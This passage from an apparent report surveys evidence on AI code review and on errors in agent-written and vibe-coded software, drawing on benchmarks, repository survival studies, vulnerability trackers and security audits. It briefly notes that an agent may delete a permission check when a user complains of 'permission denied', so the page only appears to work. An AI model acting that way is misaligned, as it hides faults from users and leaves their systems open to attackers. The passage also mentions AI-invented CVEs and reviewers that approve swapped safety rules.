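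*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, from October 2026, has the most informative figures on newer models. Its benchmark has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects, each built around a real bug that somebody later confirmed and fixed. In half the tasks, a human reviewer caught the bug before the merge. In the other half, the bug got through, and the researchers traced it from the later fix to the pull request that introduced it. An agent reviews the change without being told it contains a bug, and succeeds if the bug is among its first five findings.

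Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. A review took about ten minutes and cost $2.97. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The second figure matters more, because it shows how many of the bugs that passed human review in these projects the agent could have stopped.

Yang, He and colleagues then estimated which conditions make a bug harder to find, holding the others constant. The table converts their odds ratios to percentages, assuming the agent would otherwise have a 50% chance of finding the bug.

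| Condition | Chance of finding the bug |
|---|---|
| The diff shows the bug directly | 72% |
| The bug is severe | 66% |
| The change is much larger than average (by one standard deviation) | 37% |
| The change is itself a bug fix | 34% |
| The bug affects usability | 31% |

Pull request size matters because the median is growing. Bug fixes may cause trouble because the agent concentrates on whether the fix works and overlooks what else it breaks. Changes that mix source code, tests and settings were also harder to review.

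The agents' detection rate fell by as much as 25.5% on 800 further tasks from a large company's private code. Only 22.8% of those bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks. This difference explained about a fifth of the drop, and the rest has other causes, such as business rules that don't appear in public code. A team with a large private codebase can therefore expect a detection rate below 72%.

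Across the six strongest models, agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and wrote a finding about that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their turns reading and searching, and ran code in about 8%. In a task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because it was described as working in both a code comment and the pull request description. A confident false description can therefore mislead AI reviewers as well as people.

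The benchmark counts bugs found and ignores false alarms. Opus 5 wrote about six findings per review. At most a few of these concern the known bug, and somebody has to go through the rest. Review agents are also hard to grade. In *CR-Bench-v2*, a November 2026 benchmark of these agents, three expert developers labelled the same 60 reviews, and agreement between any two of them ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. Severity mattered here too, as an agent using the older GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of high-severity defects and 27.0% of medium ones.

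### More effort or a different model

Many teams let an AI reviewer decide whether a change may proceed. Shen and colleagues tested this on 90 patches that agents had written for Django and that had already passed the ordinary tests. They labelled 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, mostly according to the stricter tests. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers had the issue text and the project, and could run code. The table shows how many of the 55 wrong patches each reviewer accepted.

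| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 26 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36 | 33 | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 | 35 | 28 |

Effort mattered more than the choice of model. Raising effort from low to high stopped 12 more wrong patches with Opus and 15 more with Haiku, while replacing Haiku with Opus at high effort stopped only three more. Haiku at high effort cost less than a cent per review, about 8% of the price of Opus at medium. For Opus, nearly all of the gain came between low and medium. The reviewers rarely rejected a correct patch, with two to four false alarms in most settings and seven in the worst. Even the best setting let through 45% of the wrong patches.

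Some of those acceptances may have been right. A model later checked the 55 patches labeled wrong and judged that the issue clearly required the tested behavior for only six of them and didn't require it for 32. Without those 32, the data no longer reliably show that effort helps. No person has repeated the check, so the true rate of wrong acceptances is still unknown.

The reviewers' written comments were more useful than their verdicts. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the comments described the fault that the stricter test checks for. Haiku at high effort did so for 16 of the 28 wrong patches it accepted. Someone who read Haiku's comments would have had some warning about 43 of the 55 wrong patches, but a gate that acts only on pass or fail ignores the comments.

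### When the broken rule isn't in the code

Large benchmarks mix many kinds of bugs. Zietsman instead planted bugs in small Python functions to see which ones a model can find without being told the rule the code should follow. The first five were textbook errors, such as a search that stops one step too early, and Claude found all five in every run.

Zietsman next tested functions that broke a professional convention. Claude did well on these too at first, but Zietsman noticed that the descriptions at the top of the functions stated the convention, so Claude only had to compare the code with the description. With neutral descriptions, Claude still found three of the five bugs in every run, because the code contained hints, such as a fixed 365 in an insurance premium calculation. It found a fourth in four of the five runs. It always missed the fifth, in a function that estimated interest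 rates between two dates linearly, where bond markets use a logarithmic method. That function's code was tidy and its arithmetic correct, and each time Claude raised some other, minor concern and approved it.

A third experiment gave five more functions to four AI reviewers, with five runs each.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
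| Calculation of an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| When the gas industry's day begins | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Check digit in a ship's identity number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Reserve fuel for jet and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Which diagnosis codes may come first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the aviation function, the planted bug swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. Claude's reviews gave the swapped values as the official rule in all five runs. Gemini found the swap every time, so a reviewer from another company can help when its training covered the convention. None of the four found the bug in the medical function, where a code for the external cause of an injury must not be the main diagnosis.

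Amazon Q's detections fell from five to two when Zietsman removed an unused import that hinted at the bug in the gas function. The experiments used only 15 functions, and Zietsman chose the bugs to test a theory that AI review is circular without an outside specification, so the percentages don't describe ordinary code. They do show that detection can range from 0% to 100%, depending on whether the reviewer can infer the broken rule from the code or remembers it from training.

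A current AI reviewer would probably flag the missing check on the download page, because this type of fault is well known and the reviewer can find an `owner_id` column in the file that defines `Document`. It is less likely to catch the fault in the discount code if nothing in the project records where the shop is.

### How AI comments affect the human reviewer

An AI reviewer usually comments on a change first, and a person then reads the change with those comments in view. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested this arrangement in a controlled experiment with expert developers, using ChatGPT's reviews of code with planted faults. ChatGPT missed more than half of the faults on average, and developers who had seen its review found barely any faults beyond those it listed.

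In one experiment, developers who reviewed code with an AI's comments found more minor issues than those who reviewed without help, but no more serious ones, and they weren't faster or more confident. This is probably because a list of findings sends developers to particular lines, and checking those leaves less time to look for what is missing. Today's AI reviewers would list more of the serious faults, so the result may not hold for them. But a list draws attention to the listed lines whatever the model's quality, and developers are most likely to miss the faults it leaves out. Developers could try reading the change before they open the AI's comments, although the experiment didn't test that.

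Yang and colleagues cite an industry study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant. Pull requests also took longer to close on average.

### How the checks combine

Suppose the drafts for a project contain D errors. Hand-editing finds a share e of them, human review finds a share r of those that reach it, and automated checks find a share t of those still left. The number of surviving errors is

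S = D(1 − e)(1 − r)(1 − t).

If a model's draft contains 100 errors and editing by hand catches 60% of them, 40 remain. Human review that catches half of those leaves 20, and automated checks that catch 40% of the rest leave 12. Without editing and review, the same checks would leave 60. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured all of them on one project.

If the team doubles its output, so that D = 200, and reviewers with twice as much to read find only 30% of the errors, about 34 errors survive (200 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6), nearly three times as many as before. To get back to 12 through automation alone, the team would have to raise t from 0.4 to almost 0.8. That is more than Opus 5 achieved on the open-source benchmark, and its score there included bugs that people found easy.

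The formula is exact only if each share refers to the errors that reach that check. People usually measure each check separately on fresh errors and multiply the results. This assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that the errors one check misses are no harder for the next to find than any others. Two checks that each find half of 100 errors leave 25 if they are independent, but 50 if they both miss the same half.

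In practice, different checks catch some of the same errors. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, but 22 of these were the same patches. Both models accepted 21 of the wrong patches, compared with about 13 expected from independent reviewers with the same scores. Yang and colleagues' data show less overlap between people and agents. The dataset was built so that human reviewers had caught half of the bugs. Adding Opus 5 would have raised the total to 82.1%, compared with 86% if the checks had been independent.

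Overlap arises because some errors are hard for both people and tools to find. Suppose that 60 of the 100 errors are slips and 40 are misunderstandings of what the code should do. Editing finds 80% of the slips and 30% of the misunderstandings, or 60 errors in total. On the original 100 errors, the automated checks, including tests that the model wrote, would find 60% of the slips and 10% of the misunderstandings, or 40 in total. These overall rates are the same as before, and multiplying the two miss rates would predict 24 surviving errors. But editing misses 12 slips and 28 misunderstandings, and the automated checks then miss about 5 of those slips and 25 of those misunderstandings. Of the 30 errors that survive, five out of six are misunderstandings.

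Adding another check of the same kind does little about those 25. In Zietsman's medical example, four reviewers missed the bug in all 20 of their combined attempts, while a single scenario stating the rule caught it.

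## How many errors reach the committed code

The formula for surviving errors requires the number of errors in the draft, which nobody knows for a real project. A surviving error also goes unrecorded until somebody runs into it. Researchers therefore search the history of finished projects for later signs of errors, and compare how often those signs follow code written by agents and code written by people.

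### What a project's history records

Reverts are the easiest sign of errors to count, because Git, the program most projects use to record changes, normally puts the word "Revert" in the new commit's message. Only about one commit in a hundred is a revert. A developer who finds a small fault usually fixes it and keeps the rest of the change.

To include those repairs, researchers take the lines that a bug fix changed, use Git to find the commit that last wrote them, and attribute the bug to that commit. This technique, called SZZ after its inventors' initials, relies on recognising bug fixes. Researchers usually do this by looking for words such as "fix" or "error" in the commit message, but developers use those words loosely.

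Survival studies measure how long each line stays unchanged after the merge, rather than counting bugs. Code that people rewrite within days may well have had something wrong with it, but people also change good code to add a feature or follow a new formatting rule.

Static analysis of the committed code can find errors that nobody has noticed yet, but many of its warnings are harmless.

A few vulnerabilities become CVEs, numbered entries in a public catalogue. Someone has to find and report the flaw first, and the catalogue mostly covers software that other people install, so flaws in a shop's own checkout page rarely appear there.

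The download page shows how much these measures can miss. Suppose a developer eventually notices the fault and adds the missing ownership check.

| Measure | How the faulty page would appear |
|---|---|
| Reverts | Not at all, because the developer added a line and undid nothing |
| Bug fixes traced by line | Probably not at all, because the fix changed no old line that could be traced |
| Line survival | As a success, because all the original lines are still there |
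| Scanner findings | Probably not at all, because no general pattern says who owns a document |
| CVEs | Only if other people install the software and somebody reports the flaw |

### Reverts and bug fixes across 180 million repositories

The census of 180 million repositories by Khosravani and Mockus also covers what happened to agents' commits afterwards. It compares commits by three agents with commits by people in the same projects. The data ends in autumn 2025, so the results describe models older than Claude Opus 4.5.

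| Agent | Agent's commits reverted | Human commits reverted | Bug fixes following the agent's commits, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.33 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.56 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 0.38 |

Claude Code's commits were reverted 32% less often than human ones, and Aider's 82% less often. OpenHands' were reverted more often. Khosravani and Mockus think this may be because it is used more in new projects, where developers try things out and discard them. The human rate varied from 0.90% to 1.6% between the three groups of projects, so the revert rate depends about as much on the project as on who wrote the commit. Reverts didn't become more common at the company that doubled its output.

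The last column uses a simplified form of SZZ. When a person fixes a bug in a file, this method looks up the previous commit to that file. Suppose Claude Code made 30% of a project's commits. If Claude's commits needed repair as often as anybody else's, about 30% of these previous commits would be its own. A ratio of 0.33 would mean that only about 10% were.

The shortcut seems sound, since on 357 fixes it agreed with standard line-by-line tracing 99% of the time about whether an agent or a person had written the earlier change. However, the archive was missing between 15% and 46% of the most recent commits, so the previous commit on record is often not the actual previous commit. Khosravani and Mockus call this column their weakest evidence on quality.

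The measure also counts only bugs that people fixed, so it leaves out Claude Code's repairs of its own mistakes, which developers often ask it to make. In these projects, 55.4% of Claude Code's commits were worded as bug fixes, compared with 41.8% of human commits. Some of the gap between 0.33 and 1 may therefore exist only because people and agents tend to fix their own code. The revert rates are better evidence because they compare commits from the same projects and periods, but they cover only faults bad enough for somebody to undo the whole change.

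### How long agents' lines last

GitClear, a firm that measures code changes, reported that the share of lines developers revert or rewrite within two weeks rose between 2020 and 2023, as coding assistants spread. If the same were true of code written by agents, developers would soon discard much of it and spend the time they had saved on rewriting it.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tested this idea on 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests in 215 open-source repositories. (This is a different team from the Rahman and colleagues who surveyed reviewers.) All were merged before August 2025, and the researchers followed every line until the end of that year. Most of the agents' pull requests came from Copilot, Codex and Devin, and only 31 came from Claude Code.

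The study reports its results as hazard ratios, and a ratio below 1 means that the agent's code lasts longer than human code. Suppose that on a given day people change two in every 1,000 human-written lines that have stayed untouched so far. A hazard ratio of 0.5 would mean that they change one in every 1,000 untouched agent-written lines that day, and a ratio of 2 would mean that they change four.

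The agents' lines had a ratio of 0.83 compared with human code in the same repository. By the end of the year, 28.0% of the agents' lines had changed, against 34.5% of the human lines. The agents that a developer starts and supervises, mainly Copilot and Codex, had a ratio of 0.76. Devin, which its maker presents as an autonomous engineer, had a ratio of 0.95, too close to 1 to show a difference.

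These figures weight every pull request equally. When every line was weighted equally instead, the overall ratio was 0.91, with a confidence interval of 0.69 to 1.20. Agents' code as a whole did not change sooner than human code in any of the designs that Rahman and colleagues tried, which is a safer conclusion than that it lasts longer. The advantage appeared only later, with a ratio of 1.01 in the first two weeks, the window GitClear uses, and 0.65 after 90 days. The median merge date was also about two months later for the supervised agents' pull requests than for the human ones. Among pull requests merged in the same repository and month, the supervised agents' ratio was 0.96, although few repositories had both kinds in one month.

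Lines can also last for reasons unrelated to quality. About 36% of the supervised agents' lines were in test files, compared with 24% of human lines, and people change test files less often. Adjusting for this and for each file's history removed only about a quarter of the overall difference. A team may also leave bad code alone because nobody understands it well enough to change it safely (comprehension debt).

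Rahman and colleagues therefore looked at why people changed the lines. If agents' code lasted only because its defects surfaced late, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the eventual changes to it than of the changes to people's code. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the changes to agents' code and 32.5% of the changes to people's code, a small difference that could be due to chance.

### Studies that found more trouble

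In November, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab reviewed less favourable results from other researchers in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026). Takerngsaksiri and colleagues measured how often a pull request needed a later one to fix it. Within 30 days, this was true of 3.68% of agents' pull requests and 2.34% of human ones, a difference of about 13 in every 1,000. Of the fixes to agents' code, 69.6% came from the same agent that wrote it, which supports the suspicion that the census undercounts such repairs.

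Popescu and colleagues followed the first commit of each pull request for three weeks. Human commits kept all their lines slightly more often than commits from any of the five agents. Xia and Miller found that, in 182 repositories, agents' lines disappeared at about the same rate as human lines overall, but bug fixes removed agents' lines more often (hazard ratio 1.49).

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied whole projects that had adopted the Cursor editor, identifying them by the editor's configuration file. Development sped up after adoption, but the gain didn't last. Scanner warnings and code complexity rose and stayed higher.

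The configuration file shows that a team set up Cursor, but not which code it generated. Khosravani and Mockus found the file in 28,909 projects but couldn't attribute any commits to the tool. The rise in warnings and complexity is therefore measured across the whole project, including code that people wrote by hand. Neither is an error, but Singh and colleagues found that reviewers let more errors through when code is complex.

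CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, reported 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written pull requests as in human-written ones. The company benefits from a high figure. Its tool also reviews pull requests before they are merged, so the count includes problems that someone later fixed and is a better measure of errors in drafts than in committed code.

Schreiber and Tippe (2025) scanned 7,703 files that developers had credited to ChatGPT, Copilot or similar tools in public repositories. The scan found no security problems in most of them. This doesn't show whether people would have written safer code, and developers who credit a tool openly may be more careful than average.

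A randomised trial, *Echoes of AI* (2025), removes some of these doubts. Borg and colleagues had developers add a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. They then randomly assigned the finished versions to other developers, who had to extend them without AI. These developers did not take significantly longer with the AI-assisted versions, and the resulting code was not significantly worse. This is the most direct evidence that code drafted with a model needn't be harder to maintain. But the trial used one small application and assistants older than today's agents, and the results may differ for a team whose code grows for years without anybody reading it closely.

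### The same code, longer-lived and shorter-lived

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab reanalyzed their own data to find out why the survival studies disagree. The studies had used different repositories and different methods of measurement, so the November paper keeps the code fixed and changes only the method. The table gives hazard ratios relative to human code, across all the repositories, for each unit of analysis. A block is a run of consecutive lines that a pull request adds.

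| What counts as one unit | Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| A line | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| A pull request | 0.72 | 1.19 |
| A block of lines | 0.83 | 1.56 |

Devin's code seems to last slightly longer than human code when counted by line, but it changes 1.56 times as fast when counted by block. Of Devin's three figures, only the block one is statistically significant, but a researcher's published result would still have depended on whether they counted lines or blocks in the same commits.

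Most of the gap comes from one pull request, in which Devin added 36,537 lines to pdfme, a tool for producing PDF files. These lines make up 41.7% of Devin's total in the dataset, and people later changed only 4.8% of them. Without that pull request, Devin's ratio per line rises from 0.90 to 1.42. Counting blocks is more useful than counting lines to a developer who wants to know how her next small change will fare, because it describes a typical piece of code rather than the bulk of it.

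The share of lines counted as changed also depends on how lines are followed. Some researchers check whether a line is still at its old line number, so inserting a line above it counts as a change. When the first author traced 300 lines by hand, only 35.9% of the changes found this way were real, compared with 98.7% for a method that follows a line when it moves. Leaving in bundled and generated files, which projects regenerate in one go, raised the share of changed human lines from 25.0% to 46.5%, which made agents' code look far more durable than it was.

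One commit to the lingo.dev project shows several of these problems. It restyled 128 lines of Devin's code to pass the project's automated style check. A survival study counts 128 changes to Devin's code, although 111 affected only names, values or formatting. A keyword search also counts the commit as a bug fix because its message begins with "fix". A statistical model that treats each line as independent evidence counts 128 events, although they all came from one person's decision.

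Treating lines of code as independent makes weak results look certain. Rahman and colleagues ran 22 versions of the comparison between Devin's code and human code across all repositories. When they treated each line as independent, Devin's code changed significantly sooner in 15 versions. When they accounted for lines in the same repository tending to change together, it did so in only three, about as many as when they shuffled the labels at random.

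They then combined the choices into 88 analyses, half for each group of agents, with the stricter treatment of uncertainty.

| Code from | Lasts longer than human code | No clear difference | Changes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code | 24 | 19 | 1 |
| Devin | 1 | 40 | 3 |

The result for the supervised agents is fairly solid, though Copilot accounts for most of it. The result for Devin is almost uninformative, because only 31 repositories contained both its code and human code, and the comparison could detect only differences of about threefold or more.

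The finding that bug fixes remove agents' lines more often is also uncertain. When Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data, the hazard ratio was 0.68 when they used keywords to identify bug fixes and 1.37 when they used language models, and neither was statistically significant. After they corrected the models' labels for known mistakes, about one in four of the commits that changed the code was a bug fix, whether an agent or a person had written that code.

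A manager who reads that AI code is rewritten more or less often than human code should therefore ask how the rewriting was counted. A team's own figures can also mislead. In one project in the dataset, people changed 17% of the lines written by supervised agents and 93% of those written by humans, while in another they changed 73% of the agents' lines and 1% of the humans'.

### Vulnerabilities on the public record

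Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* tracks published vulnerabilities that code from AI tools introduced, whereas survival studies count changes, most of which have nothing to do with errors. The newest count on the radar's site lists 78 vulnerabilities from May 2025 to 24 March 2026, 43 of them critical or high in severity. The lab found them by scanning 46,831 advisories (public warnings about flaws).

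According to Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar*, the project starts from the commit that fixed a vulnerability and uses Git to find the commit that introduced it. It then looks for an AI tool's signature on the commit that introduced the flaw. Finally, language models check whether the AI-written change caused the flaw.

Several entries resemble the missing ownership check. OpenClaw, a program that connects an AI agent to chat services, let its owner list the people allowed to use it, but two versions checked the list incorrectly. One compared it with senders' display names, which senders can change, so an attacker could get in by taking a name on the list. The other was supposed to accept messages only from listed users, but accepted them from everybody when the list was empty.

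Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports 6 new cases for January 2026, 15 for February and 35 for March. These counts don't show whether the error rate rose, because people were also committing much more AI-written code over those months. Nobody knows how much of that code is in use, so we can't calculate the rate.

The 78 cases are also a minority of the real ones. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the project, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that the true number was probably five to ten times higher than the 74 cases confirmed at the time. OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories and seemed heavily vibe-coded, but the lab could confirm only about 20 cases because most traces of AI had disappeared from its history. The method also needs a fix commit to start from, and only 24% of the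 scanned advisories came with a fix. The 0.17% share (78 of 46,831) therefore doesn't show that people wrote the vulnerable code in the other 99.8%.

Raw CVE counts can also be too high. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had made up 54 of them. They had still reached the US government's official database. The Radar should be less vulnerable to this, because an invented flaw usually has no fix to trace, but anyone who plots total CVEs against the spread of AI coding will count some flaws that don't exist.

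One Radar entry is a flaw in pdfme, the project that received the 36,537 lines from Devin that hardly anybody changed. The flaw, which the lab traced to Devin, lets a small compressed file expand until the program runs out of memory. The public listing doesn't show whether the flaw was in those lines, but it was in the project's code, and anyone measuring survival would have counted each day it went unchanged as a point in the code's favour.

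### Why the comparisons mislead

Even a perfect measure of errors would not show how agents compare with people, because developers choose which tasks to give an agent, so the two do different work. An agent's code will need fewer repairs if it gets the routine tasks, and may need more if it gets the jobs nobody wants.

A study of pull requests and a study of commits can also reach different conclusions about the same agent, because the agent may do different kinds of work in each. Khosravani and Mockus found that new features made up 45% of Devin's pull requests but only 21% of the commits it made directly, while fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the direct commits. Rahman and colleagues found that the supervised agents' ratio stayed almost unchanged, at 0.77, when they compared only tasks of the same type in the same repository, which suggests that task type doesn't explain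 their result. Task difficulty might, but no repository records it.

Commit size also distorts the figures. In a small sample, OpenHands added a median of 52 lines per commit, and people in the same projects added 28. If one line in every 1,000 were faulty, whoever wrote it, about 2.8% of 28-line commits and 5.1% of 52-line commits would contain a fault, so the agent would look almost twice as error-prone per commit. OpenHands' commits were reverted 1.34 times as often as human ones, but they were about 1.9 times as long, so they may have been reverted less per line. Anyone comparing pull requests should check whether the agent's were larger. A large change is still riskier to merge, even if its error rate per line is no higher, and agents produce more large changes.

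Undetected AI code blurs the comparison from the other side. Suppose agents' code has ρ times as many errors as human code, but a share c of the supposedly human code also came from a model. The ratio that a researcher observes is then

R = ρ / (1 − c + cρ).

If agents' code has 1.6 times as many errors as human code, but 5.5% of the code labelled human is actually AI code, a researcher would measure a ratio of 1.55. If half of it is AI code, the measured ratio falls to 1.23. This calculation assumes that the mislabelled code has the same error rate as other AI code. Under that assumption, mislabelling always moves the measured ratio toward 1, whether agents make more or fewer errors than people.

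Rahman and colleagues estimated the 5.5% from 200 supposedly human pull requests created in the first half of 2025. They looked for signs that a tool had written the code or its description, so they would have missed code that a developer pasted from a chat window without saying so. The share is probably much higher now that agents write much more code, often under the developer's own name. Newer studies will therefore tend to find smaller differences between AI and human code, even if the code itself hasn't changed.

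Finally, a repository contains the code after any human edits. Rahman and colleagues checked 325 merged pull requests that the dataset credited to agents. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67.1% of them, agent and human had both made some in 21.8%, and people had made all of them in 6.2%. The rest were unclear. These figures understate human editing, because the history doesn't show corrections a developer makes on her own computer before the first commit.

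So committed code from agents and from people can contain the same number of errors even when the drafts did not. Suppose an agent's draft has 100 errors and a person's has 60. If the checks catch 70% of the agent's errors and 50% of the person's, 30 errors reach the repository in both cases. But stricter review of agents' code is unlikely to explain all of the favourable results, since many of the agent pull requests from mid-2025 in Agarwal and colleagues' sample had no human review.

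## What happens when nobody reads the code

Most results on committed code come from projects where somebody could still read what the agent wrote. A vibe coder usually skips both hand-editing and human review, so in the formula for surviving errors, r drops to zero and e reflects only what the user notices while using the program.

The agent can still run the code, write tests and fix what fails, and the user can try out the result. A professional team that stops reading the code may still have an existing test suite and a code scanner. Someone building an application alone, on a website that turns descriptions into software, often has neither.

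### What trying out a program can show

A shop owner who can't read code can still catch some errors, because he knows what he asked for. He'll notice buttons that don't work, wrong totals, a checkout that crashes, or an endlessly scrolling list where he wanted separate pages.

But he tests the shop as a single honest customer, logged in under his own name and entering sensible input. The download page opens his own documents and never shows him anyone else's, so he sees no sign that the ownership check is missing.

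Exposed keys are just as hard to notice. A key is a password that one program uses to identify itself to another, as when the shop's website connects to its payment company. Part of a website's code runs in the visitor's browser, so every visitor downloads it. If the model puts the payment key in that part, payments still go through, but anyone who opens the browser's developer tools can copy the key.

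Suppose the shop shows customer reviews. The owner tests the form by submitting "Fits well" and sees it on the page. A safe page also converts the characters that a browser would otherwise treat as code. Without that step, an attacker can submit a short program as a review, and it will run in the browser of everyone who opens the page. The owner is unlikely to find this flaw because he has no reason to type a program into his own review box.

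Users re-prompt when they see something go wrong, so re-prompting doesn't help with faults they don't notice. It can also make the code less secure. If a user complains about a "permission denied" message, the agent can delete the permission check, and the page then works when the user tries it again.

### Who wrote which line

SWE-chat, the collection of logged agent sessions, gives the most detailed view of people who let an agent write nearly all the code. The developers whose sessions it contains had installed Entire, an open-source tool that saves each session's transcript and links it to the resulting commit. The current version of the collection covers January to September 2026, and about 69% of its sessions come from Claude Code.

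Entire compares snapshots taken during a session with the commit to work out what share of the committed lines came from the agent. Baumann and colleagues traced the lines in more detail. They started with each file as it was before the session and replayed all the agent's edits in order. After each edit, they compared the file with its previous state and tagged every line as either old or the agent's. Finally, they checked which of the agent's lines were in the commit.

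Survival rate is the share of the agent's final version that the developer commits. Coding efficiency, as Baumann and colleagues call it, is the committed code as a share of everything the agent produced. Suppose the agent writes 100 lines and then replaces ten of them, producing 110 in all. If the developer commits 66, the survival rate is 66% and the coding efficiency is 60%. The real figures are 65.4% and 59.4%.

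The table sorts the sessions by the agent's share of the committed lines. Costs and times are medians.

| | Human-only | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's share of committed lines | 0% | Between 0% and 99% | 99% or more |
| Share of sessions | 25.0% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Agent's output that reached the commit | – | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Cost per 100 committed lines | $1.33 | $0.92 | $2.71 |
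| Time per 100 committed lines | 7.6 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes |
| Vulnerabilities introduced per 1,000 lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Vulnerabilities fixed per 1,000 lines | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In human-only sessions, people used the agent to explain code, find bugs or handle Git, and wrote the committed lines themselves. The share of vibe-coded sessions rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in the most recent months.

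Coding efficiency rose from 44.3% in the first release of the data, in April 2026, to 59.4% in a later one. Between the two, the dataset grew from 205 repositories to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85%. The rise therefore reflects a different mix of people and tools as well as any improvement in the models.

Developers chose not to commit about 30% of the code the agents produced, which accounts for most of the lost code. The agents replaced another 8% themselves, and people overwrote less than 3% by hand. The researchers checked 100 deletions to see whether the code had survived in another form, and in 92 of them nothing like it appeared in the commit. These developers corrected drafts mostly by discarding parts or asking the agent again, and seldom by editing.

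Vibe coders kept more of the code their agents wrote. The agents may have understood these users better, or the users may have checked the code less closely. The logs don't show which.

Users who didn't read the code complained as often as everyone else: in every mode, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. Including interruptions, the figure is 50.2%. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, labelled the prompts. In a test on 100 prompts, it agreed with people 79 times on whether a prompt was pushback, so the figures are only precise enough to say "about half". The agents asked a clarifying question in about 3% of turns, so the user has to notice wrong assumptions. Someone who only tries out the program can notice one only if it affects what the program visibly does.

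The session cost per committed line is about three times as high for vibe coding as for collaborative work, but this comparison favours the other modes. It divides the cost of the session by all the lines in the commit, including those the developer typed herself, so even a human-only session can have a price per line. It also leaves out the time she spent typing those lines before or after the session, so it doesn't show which way of working is cheapest overall.

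### Vulnerabilities per thousand lines

Baumann and colleagues counted vulnerabilities by running the scanner Semgrep on each project just before and just after every commit. They attributed a finding to a commit if it appeared only in the later scan and in a file that the commit had changed. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines, almost four times the rate for human-only commits and about three times the rate for collaborative ones.

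That is a large gap, but several things weaken it as evidence about unread code. Two of Semgrep's rules produced 46% of all findings. One of them, which accounts for a third, checks the files that automate a project's builds on GitHub. It flags a file that refers to somebody else's code by a label the owner can later point at different code. This is a real risk, but it has nothing to do with whether the application itself is safe.

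The developers are volunteers, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. People who abandoned an agent's work entirely left no commit, so they don't appear in the data.

The modes also cover different kinds of work. The vulnerability rate for all commits together is 0.13, barely above the human-only rate. If that figure pools all the added lines, vibe-coded commits contributed at most about 6% of them, despite coming from 41% of the sessions, and the human-only commits must have been far larger on average. Very large commits often contain copied or generated files, in which a scanner finds few vulnerabilities per line, and a new project has more setup files to get wrong than an established one. Baumann and colleagues adjusted their cost comparison for the type of request and project, but they report the vulnerability rates unadjusted.

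Finally, the label depends on who wrote the lines, so 0.47 is the rate for code that agents wrote almost entirely. SWE-chat can't show whether the rate is higher for code that nobody read.

### An audit of 200 live applications

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, studied finished software that the public could use. They searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code and of Lovable, a website that builds applications from descriptions, and found 74,800 repositories. They removed tutorials, tiny projects and poorly documented ones, then kept those where an agent had made the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines. That left 9,041 applications, almost all of them websites. The median length was 8,254 lines, and the median time from first commit to last was about eight and a half days.

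The researchers drew a random sample of 200 from the 984 web applications that were live on the internet. Two coding agents, one running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other GPT-5.3-Codex, audited each one with two sets of security instructions. The four audits produced 11,150 reports, or 2,125 after the researchers merged duplicates. Another agent then traced whether an attacker's input could reach each flaw and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live site. Two of the researchers examined the 1,287 reports that passed this check and kept a flaw only if both judged that an attacker could use it.

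The 200 applications had 1,186 identified vulnerabilities. Of these applications, 182 (91%) had at least one, with a median of six among those. About 18% of the vulnerabilities were critical and another 47% were high in severity. The largest group was missing or incomplete permission checks, like the flaw in the download page, which affected 64% of the applications. Unsafe handling of input affected 54%, and faulty logins affected 51.5%. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reports the same kinds of faults in a scan of seven early prototypes, including missing login checks and passwords written into the code.

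The audit probably didn't miss much. Two outside security researchers examined 20 of the applications without seeing the audit's results and found nothing new, and the same procedure found 95.7% of the known flaws in a practice application. Because the audit involves trying to attack the site, it also finds flaws that a user can't.

Deng and colleagues didn't audit hand-written websites, so the 91% has no human baseline. A beginner's first hand-written online shop might do no better. The sample includes only applications whose code is public, and it sorts them by tool, not by model, so the results mix several model generations. The audit does establish that most vibe-coded websites in the sample had a serious flaw while real visitors could reach them.

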